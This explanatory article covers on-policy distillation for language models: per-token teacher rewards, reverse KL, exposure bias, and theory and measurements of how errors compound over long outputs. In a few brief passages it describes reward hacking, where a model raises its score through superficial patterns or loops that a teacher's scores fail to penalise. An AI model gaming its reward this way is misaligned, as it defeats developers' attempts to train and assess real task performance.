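# How training rewards lose reliability over long model outputs, and how small errors compound

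## Background: training a model on scores for its own outputs

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which can hold more than 100,000. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete output produced this way during training. The prefix is the part of the rollout already written when the next token is chosen. The depth of a token is its distance from the start of the rollout, measured in tokens or, for a model that acts over many turns, in turns. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation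 is the prompt plus the prefix, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself.

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of language and facts. They then post-train it to shape particular behavior, such as following instructions or working through a math problem. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which involves letting the model write, scoring the text, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. The score is called the reward.

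The outputs can be very long. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed their models up to 38,912 tokens per answer on competition mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training system for sequences of a million tokens. A reward that is reliable for a one-paragraph answer may be much less reliable at these lengths.

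### Where the reward comes from

Some tasks need only a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests. Yang and colleagues write that well-designed rules of this kind are highly precise and prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better. But a checker covers only what a deterministic rule can express, and it usually gives one verdict for the whole rollout. In an example from *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an essay by Kevin Lu of the US company Thinking Machines Lab, a model wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question, and the verdict doesn't show whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a mistake in the addition. The essay describes such feedback as a fixed number of bits per rollout, however many tokens the rollout contains.

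When no rule exists for scoring a quality, such as the helpfulness of an essay, developers use a reward model, a model trained to score or rank outputs, often on records of human preferences. A process reward model scores each step of an output separately. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compares two designs. Outcome reward models produce steady scores with little computation but are more open to reward hacking through superficial patterns. Generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation, resist hacking better, but their scores vary more. *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping conventional scalar reward models altogether. The model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics, and it learns to judge alongside learning to answer.

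The training signal can also come from a teacher, a second language model that is usually stronger or more specialized than the student, the model being trained. The teacher's next-token probabilities serve as the signal, so the student gets a separate score for every token. Nobody has to collect preferences or write a checker at this stage.

### Exposure bias, and scoring the student's own text

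The older way to use a teacher is off-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes answers and the student is trained to reproduce them. It is called off-policy because the text comes from a policy other than the student's. It works well enough that many small models start this way. However, the student trains only on prefixes that the teacher wrote, while in use it must continue from prefixes that it wrote itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If the student makes an early error that the teacher never makes, the next token follows a prefix unlike anything in the training data. Another error then becomes more likely, and the text moves even further from what the student was trained on. Thinking Machines Lab considers this problem especially acute for long outputs.

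Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of its own outputs can make it worse. Thinking Machines Lab sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them, and its score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests this happens because any finite batch differs slightly from the distribution it was sampled from, so the first updates change the model a little, and the fixed dataset is then text from a different policy than the one being trained.

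On-policy distillation avoids both problems by training the student on its own fresh rollouts, with the teacher scoring every token. Thinking Machines Lab compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning on outcomes is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having an engine grade each of the novice's own moves.

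The student generates a batch of rollouts, and the software records the probability the student gave to each token. The teacher then processes the same rollouts in a single pass, without generating any text, to compute its own probability for each token. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and those with negative rewards less probable. Rollouts do not have to finish, because no reward depends on a final answer.

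### The per-token reward and the reverse KL

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. Let $\pi_\theta$ stand for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher. The student gave the token the probability $p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the teacher gives it $q_t = \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The per-token reward is

$$r_t = \log q_t - \log p_t.$$

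If the student gave probability 0.6 to a token and the teacher gives it 0.3, the reward is $\log(0.3/0.6)$, about −0.69 in natural logarithms, and the update makes the token less likely after that prefix. If the teacher gives it 0.9 instead, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, about +0.41, and the token becomes more likely.

Penalties can be much larger than rewards. This token would score only +0.51 if the teacher gave it a probability of 1, but −6.9 if the teacher gave it a probability of 0.0006, and the score has no lower limit. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast the teacher's scores with outcome rewards, which, unlike those scores, have fixed limits and depend on whether the answer is right.

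Averaging over the tokens that the student might have written gives a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The expected reward at a prefix is this quantity with a minus sign. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with student probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and teacher probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The student would earn −0.69 six times in ten and +0.56 four times in ten, an average of −0.19. That average can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. The word "reverse" marks whose samples the average uses. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens and pushes the student to cover everything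 the teacher might write. Reverse KL tends to concentrate the student on continuations to which the teacher gives high probability.

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, accordingly write the objective, which training minimizes, as a sum over positions:

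$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

with $T$ for the length of the rollout. Strictly, each token should also answer for the rewards that come after it, because it changes every later prefix. Most implementations ignore this and credit a token with its own reward alone. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later rewards and saw no improvement. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, describe the shortcut as a trade: the update no longer follows the whole-rollout objective exactly, but it is much less noisy. One consequence matters for long outputs. A token that leads the student into a bad line of reasoning costs only the mismatch at that one position, whatever follows from it.

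Implementations also differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. Sampled-token scoring compares the two models only on the token the student generated. Top-k scoring compares them on the k most likely tokens, as ranked by either the student or the teacher. Full-vocabulary scoring compares them on every token in the vocabulary and so computes the reverse KL exactly.

The sampled-token version is right on average but noisy. In the two-token example, a single draw gives −0.69 or +0.56, while the true value is −0.19. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often made training unstable, so its developers switched to scoring the full vocabulary. That took special engineering because storing the complete output of many teachers was impractical. In *MOPD* (2026), a paper on merging several teachers into one student, the number of tokens the score covered mattered less than how closely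 the teacher resembled the student. With teachers from the same origin as the student, sampled-token and top-k scoring performed about equally well. With a stronger mathematics teacher from a different origin, both versions became unstable, and the top-k run collapsed at around step 18.

### Who uses it, and what it costs

The best-known compute figures come from Yang and colleagues, who used on-policy distillation to train the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their 8-billion-parameter student had already learned from teacher-written text and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours. Starting from the same student, on-policy distillation reached 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. This comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage, because distillation needs a strong teacher,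 and Qwen's large models had gone through their own four-stage post-training. But a developer who already has the teacher needs only about a tenth of the GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment on a similar student and raised its score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

Other developers adopted the method to combine skills. Training a model on one domain often makes it worse at another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. To address it, Xiaomi trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one student, sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain. By default, Xiaomi adds an outcome reward to the teacher's per-token reward. *GLM-5* uses on-policy distillation as the last stage of training, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers,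 to recover abilities that later stages had weakened. Both teams also discard tokens when the student's probabilities, as computed by the generation software and the training software, differ too much.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further by using more than ten specialist teachers to replace the stage in which its predecessor trained on a mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. The specialists themselves are still trained with reinforcement learning. The practice has kept spreading. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers and full-vocabulary scoring, while *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) uses four teachers and scores only their top 32 tokens, with forward rather than reverse KL.

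Xiaomi's results are good but uneven. After distillation, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, which tests long web searches, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the teacher scored 51.7. On a creative-writing test, it fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These scores do not show whether length caused the BrowseComp shortfall, because the student slightly outscored its teacher on Tau2-Bench, which also involves many turns, and its creative-writing score fell even though creative writing does not call for especially long outputs.

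### The unfamiliar prefix

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own prefixes, but the teacher then has to assign probabilities after text that it did not generate and might never have generated. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so training doesn't adapt it to such text.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The right answer was zero, because ice melts. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, assigned low probability to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, so those tokens received heavy penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. Penalizing the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong is arguably what a per-token score should do. But the reward measures how plausible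 a token is after a given prefix, and a wrong token after a wrong prefix can be highly plausible.

Repetition is a worse case. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as its teacher and found that the student got stuck in loops in some rollouts. The teacher, conditioned on the same looping text, also gave the repeated tokens high probability, so the reward did little to discourage them. They say the risk lies in prefixes that are common for the student and uncommon for the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab had called reverse KL "unhackable" on the ground that a low value always means behavior that is probable and desirable from the teacher's point of view. But that point of view depends on the prefix, which the student writes, so reverse KL can be low even while the student is repeating itself.

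Longer rollouts leave more room for this to happen, and Li and colleagues report that reward quality falls with depth, or how far into the rollout a token is. But the effect of depth is hard to separate from the effect of earlier errors, because a token at position 20,000 follows a lot of text, and any token in that text could have introduced an error.

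## Theory: when small errors compound and when they do not

The simplest model of long outputs treats every token as a separate chance to fail. If each token has probability $e$ of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the output, then an output of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, the chance of an error-free output is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. The error rate would have to be about one in 56,000 for an even chance of getting through the 38,912 tokens that Qwen3 allows on competition mathematics. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it.

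The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely everywhere, and that the model never repairs them. Strictly speaking, errors do not compound under these assumptions, because the thousandth token is no more likely to be wrong than the first. A longer output has more chances to fail. If errors came in clusters, more outputs would be free of errors at the same average error rate.

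The same arithmetic also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ when its accuracy per step is $p$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

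### Copying an expert

Real compounding, where one error makes later ones more likely, was a problem in robotics before it was one for language models. In imitation learning, a learner tries to reproduce an expert's decisions. The most direct method, behavior cloning, trains the learner on the situations the expert met (states) and what the expert did in them (actions). Off-policy distillation is behavior cloning with prefixes as states and next tokens as actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance gap between the learner and the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

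Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each costing at most 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. At any step, the learner has a chance of roughly $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a state the expert never visited, about which the training data contain nothing. In the worst case, the learner then pays the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 costs up to $T$, one at step 2 costs up to $T-1$, and so on, which adds up to

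$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

Doubling the length can thus quadruple the extra cost. Some tasks do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. With an error rate of 0.001 after correct items, the example's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items, compared with 0.1 if every preceding item were correct.

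### Expert labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. On-policy distillation has the same structure, except that it normally does not keep a growing dataset.

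The proof that this helps works by swapping the expert for the learner one step at a time. Imagine a run in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest, and compare it with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls everything afterwards. The swap then adds at most $u$ times the probability that learner and expert disagree at that step. After $T$ swaps, a run by the expert alone has become a run by the learner alone, so

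$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert.

The growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as tasks get longer, so the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. For example, an expert driver can steer back from the edge of the road but cannot undo a crash. If the expert can return to its normal course within a few steps, $u$ is a constant; otherwise $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. In on-policy distillation, the teacher must similarly be able to reach a good answer from a prefix the student wrote.

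The error rate $\varepsilon$ also differs between the two bounds. For a copied policy, it is the rate of disagreement with the expert on the expert's states, while for DAgger it is the rate on the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the learned policies does nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. They do not prove that this best policy is good. If the learner's states are so unusual that no available policy can match the expert on them, $\varepsilon$ stays high. They also assume that the expert's labels are always correct, so their analysis does not cover noise in a teacher's scores.

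Much long-form training penalizes only a wrong final answer. The total penalty then cannot exceed 1 however long the rollout is, and the bound for a copied policy shrinks from $\varepsilon T^2$ to $\varepsilon T$, because the student can do worse than the teacher only if it departs from the teacher somewhere. DAgger's bound is still $uT\varepsilon$, but $u$ is now at most 1, so DAgger has the lower bound only when the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. For example, if no single mistake by the student lowers the teacher's chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points, then $u = 0.1$ and DAgger's bound is ten times lower than the copied policy's for the same $\varepsilon$.

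### When length drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They study copying with the logarithmic loss, the loss that developers use to pre-train language models, which penalizes a learner according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

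$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is total reward rather than cost, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear explicitly in the formula.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. Training on the expert's runs therefore also limits the errors in the learner's own runs. The older analysis started from an error rate per step and multiplied it by the run's length twice, once for the number of chances to make a mistake and once for the number of steps that could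 follow it.

The loss is independent of task length $T$ only if three conditions hold. First, the maximum total reward $R$ must be fixed, as it is when a checker gives one mark for the final answer. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and so does the loss. Second, the set of policies must not become more complex as tasks get longer, which is plausible for a transformer because it uses the same weights at every position. Third, the set must contain the expert's policy.

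Experts that choose actions at random, as a language model does during sampling, are harder to copy. With a capped total reward, the bound still does not depend on length, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that expert labels on the states the learner visits cannot remove this growth in the worst case.

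This weakens the usual theoretical case for on-policy training, but Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task where such training works far better. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct a bad first one. A learner that copies recorded runs has to master the pattern, while one that gets labels on its own states can ignore it and learn the correction. A small student with a much larger teacher may well be in a similar position, because it probably cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, which would violate the theorem's last condition.

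In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the gap between learner and expert did not grow significantly with the length of the task on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. The gap did grow on the task closest to language, in which a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert network, as measured by the size of its weights, which was harder for the learner to copy. Performance can therefore decline with length even when errors do not compound.

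### Key tokens and repair

The results from imitation learning concern averages over states. A different reply to LeCun's argument looks at which tokens matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an output into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and $n-k$ others that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

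They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended substantially on distant context. They also argue that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context builds up, so success depends mainly on $k$.

Even with few key tokens, the decay is exponential unless $k$ grows more slowly than the output length $n$. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the decay is exponential, but at a lower rate. The table shows the formula's results for $e_{\text{key}} = 0.01$ and $e_{\text{non}} = 0$.

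| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the output | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Ten for every factor of ten in length | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Always 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that $k$ grows slowly, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. But they also describe the ratio of key tokens to all tokens as small and stable. A stable ratio would make $k$ grow in proportion to length, which would put real text in the first row. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they based their decay curves on supporting evidence and did not fit them to data.

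Their other objection is that models correct themselves partway through an output. Adding repair to the independent-error model shows how much this can matter. Suppose at each token a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability $e$, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability $c$. In a long output, the chance of being wrong at any given point settles at $e/(e+c)$. With $e = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, this is about 9%, whereas in the model without repair it approaches 100%.

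A model that reconsiders its work to repair errors can also abandon correct answers. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, therefore recommends that evaluations count abandoned correct answers as well as repaired errors. In the extended model, the abandoned answers add to $e$.

### If errors are never undone

Exponential decay returns if some errors are beyond repair. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines sequence fidelity as the probability that an output ends up within a set distance of a reference answer. For code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. He assumes that adding tokens to two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. He also assumes that at every position the model has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of producing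 a token that exceeds the tolerance on its own. Sequence fidelity $F$ over $L$ tokens then satisfies

$$F \le \gamma(L)\,\exp(-\varepsilon L),$$

where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and falls as earlier errors make later ones more likely.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, because a fixed chance of irreversible failure at every token leads to exponential decay almost by definition. If only the final answer counts, the first assumption clearly fails for a reasoning model that writes a wrong intermediate result, notices it and goes on to the right answer. Majumdar himself reads the result more narrowly. When distance measures meaning, he counts an error only once the model has committed to something from which it cannot recover the target. On that reading, $\varepsilon$ is the rate of unrecoverable errors, and his disagreement with Arbuzov and colleagues is about whether that rate stays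 above zero throughout a long output, which is an empirical question.

Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code, where tokens depend mostly on their neighbors, than in poetry, where a word can constrain a line much further on. An outside checker that corrects the text would slow the decay, and such checkers are easier to build for code. The mathematical contrast between code's local dependence and poetry's dense dependence is weak, though. He proves that $\gamma(L)$ falls no faster than some exponential under local dependence, and at least as fast as some exponential under dense dependence. Without values for the constants, the same curve could satisfy both bounds. He also measured how tokens depend on each other across only 32 positions.

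METR's figures for one AI model fit a constant rate of unrecovered failure fairly well. METR, an evaluation organization, measures the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. An agent that makes errors but recovers from them can still succeed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* quotes METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. If the failure rate were constant, 55 minutes at 50% would imply about 18 minutes at 80%. But two points are a weak test of a curve, and METR's longer tasks may be harder in ways other than length.

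### Measuring accumulation in generated text

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the imitation-learning bounds into a measurement. They compare a language model with an oracle, a stand-in for the ideal model. Let $\varepsilon_{\le l}$ be the average gap per token between the two models' predictions over the first $l$ tokens when the prefixes come from human text. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\le l}$ be the total gap over the same length when the model writes its own prefixes. If errors did not accumulate, $\mathcal{R}_{\le l}$ would equal $l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}$. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which it is higher:

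$$\%\text{ExAccErr}_{\le}(l) = \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}} \times 100.$$

Arora and colleagues applied this to the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. Their oracle was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the small model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and had it generate up to 512 tokens. The excess rose almost linearly with length, which makes the total error grow almost quadratically, as the theory allows.

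Excess error was 61% when the software always chose the most probable token, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% when sampling with extra randomness. The model's weights and its error on human text were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the prefixes. Always choosing the most probable token also tended to produce loops, such as a repeated sentence about a naval blockade. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts human text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token but only 0.40 with the error on self-written text.

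These results confirm that errors accumulated, but far less than in the worst case. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow an excess of about 51,000%. The oracle is also a weak point, because it is a small fine-tuned model that may itself handle odd machine-written prefixes poorly. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about exposure bias, and that He and colleagues (2019) found language models could recover from bad prefixes by themselves.

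More recent distillation work still finds the gap in small models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, report that in models that process images and text, accumulated error diverges further from its training-time level when the models continue from their own text. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, reduced exposure bias without student rollouts by training the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its output. Their GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters averaged 21.1 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, compared with 17.2 for standard off-policy distillation and 21.3 for the best of three on-policy methods. Like Foster and colleagues' work, this suggests that on-policy training is not the only way to limit accumulation, although the sequences were at most 512 tokens long.

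### A model's own past errors

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of a long prefix from the effect of the errors in it, which none of these measurements does. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count against later turns.

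All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors while keeping the number of turns the same, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may make more mistakes when its history is full of them because it follows the pattern.

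The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so scale had largely removed the effect of length over that range. They still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. For models answering without reasoning first, a history full of mistakes was therefore a bigger problem than a long one.

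Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Or the models may have ignored earlier turns, since the software deleted their earlier reasoning between turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that did not reason. The experiment placed the errors in earlier turns, so it did not test a model continuing one long chain of reasoning with a mistake in the middle, which is the usual situation in a reasoning rollout.

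Reasoning models could also carry out long chains of steps within a single turn. GPT-5 summed 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and never repaired, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in every 9,800 steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

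In 2026 evidence on newer models, performance still falls with length, but the tests did not control the history. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. At 13 steps on one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, running in the Claude Code agent software, scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's agent software, Codex CLI, so the decline depends on the surrounding system as well as the model. Scenes with more steps also have more parts that must work together, which makes them harder even for a model that makes no early mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses controlled tests and includes a useful comparison with irrelevant text, but it tests the same Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues.

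*KellyBench* (2026), which tests models on a long series of betting decisions, includes a case that resembles self-conditioning in an agent. As its context grew, one model could no longer format its commands and sent the same meaningless string about 50 times in a row. It wrote that it would try again with a proper command, but then sent the same string again.

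## Theory: why a teacher's scores may weaken with depth

The errors discussed so far were the student's, but the teacher's scores can also be wrong. There are two reasons to expect wrong scores to do more harm in long rollouts. First, if the training software credits each token with later rewards, bad scores near the end distort the updates for tokens near the beginning. Second, the teacher may no longer be able to tell good tokens from bad ones after a prefix it would never have written, in which case its late scores aren't useful even for the tokens they are assigned to.

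### Later rewards and immediate rewards

To turn scores into an update, the software combines each per-token reward $r_t$ with the gradient

$$s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the direction in which to change the weights so that token $y_t$ becomes more likely as quickly as possible. Minimizing the reverse KL over whole rollouts is the same as maximizing the expected sum of the rewards, and the gradient of that sum is

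$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k\right)\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)\right].$$

The rewards themselves depend on the weights, because they contain the student's log-probabilities, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.

Multiplying out gives a product $r_k s_t$ for every pair of positions. The products in which the reward comes before the token ($k < t$) also average to zero. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For the first token's logit, the raw number that the software converts into its probability, $s_t$ is +0.4 if the student draws the first token and −0.6 if it draws the second, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$. An earlier reward is already fixed when the student draws the token, so it multiplies both values by the same number and the average stays at zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that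 field, derives the same step for policies in general.

What remains is the sequence-level estimator, which credits each token with its own reward and all later ones:

$$\hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\right)s_t.$$

The token-level estimator, which most implementations use, keeps only the immediate reward:

$$\hat g_{\text{tok}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, s_t.$$

For a rollout of 1,000 tokens, the full product has a million terms. Dropping the rewards that come before each token leaves 500,500, and the token-level estimator keeps only 1,000. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives estimators between these last two by multiplying a reward that comes $d$ tokens later by $\gamma^d$. In the derivation in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), $\gamma = 1$ gives the exact sequence-level gradient and $\gamma = 0$ gives the usual token-level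 one.

Later rewards do not average out, because the choice of $y_t$ changes every prefix after it and so changes the rewards there. Leaving them out makes the token-level estimator biased, meaning its average differs from the gradient of the whole-rollout objective. Its average is still the exact gradient of a different objective. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gradient comes from treating the distribution of prefixes as fixed. Token-level training therefore teaches the student what to write after the prefixes it reaches, but not how to avoid bad prefixes. The two objectives have the same best solution if the student can match the teacher exactly, but they may lead to different compromises if the student is too small to do so.

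### How fast the noise can grow

The case for accepting this bias is that it reduces variance, the amount by which an update varies from one batch of rollouts to the next. Fu and colleagues bound the variance by assuming that no reward is larger than $B_r$ in absolute value and no token's gradient is longer than $B_s$. The token-level update adds up $T$ products, each no longer than $B_r B_s$, so

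$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{tok}}) \le T^2 B_r^2 B_s^2.$$

For the sequence-level update, they start from the full product of the two sums. Each sum can be $T$ times as large as its largest term, so the product can reach $T^2 B_r B_s$ and the variance bound is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_{\text{seq}}) \le T^4 B_r^2 B_s^2.$$

Doubling the length multiplies the token-level bound by four and the sequence-level bound by sixteen.

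These are worst-case upper bounds, and the higher one is loose. It allows the gradients of all the tokens to point the same way, but each gradient averages to zero given its prefix, so they partly cancel, and the average squared length of their sum grows only in proportion to $T$. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) uses this cancellation in a bound for policy gradients that credit each action with later rewards. Without discounting, that bound is of order $T^3$. The token-level estimator's bound is still smaller, but by a factor of $T$ rather than $T^2$.

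Most of this growth comes from adding up rewards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) considers a single reward between 0 and 1 for the whole rollout, such as a checker's verdict, and finds that the gradient noise grows at most linearly with length. A sum of per-token rewards has no such cap. The bounds of Fu and colleagues assume that each per-token reward is bounded, but the plain per-token reward has no lower limit, so the bounds strictly apply only if the software clips extreme penalties. They also leave out how the useful part of the update changes with length, and that part may grow as well.

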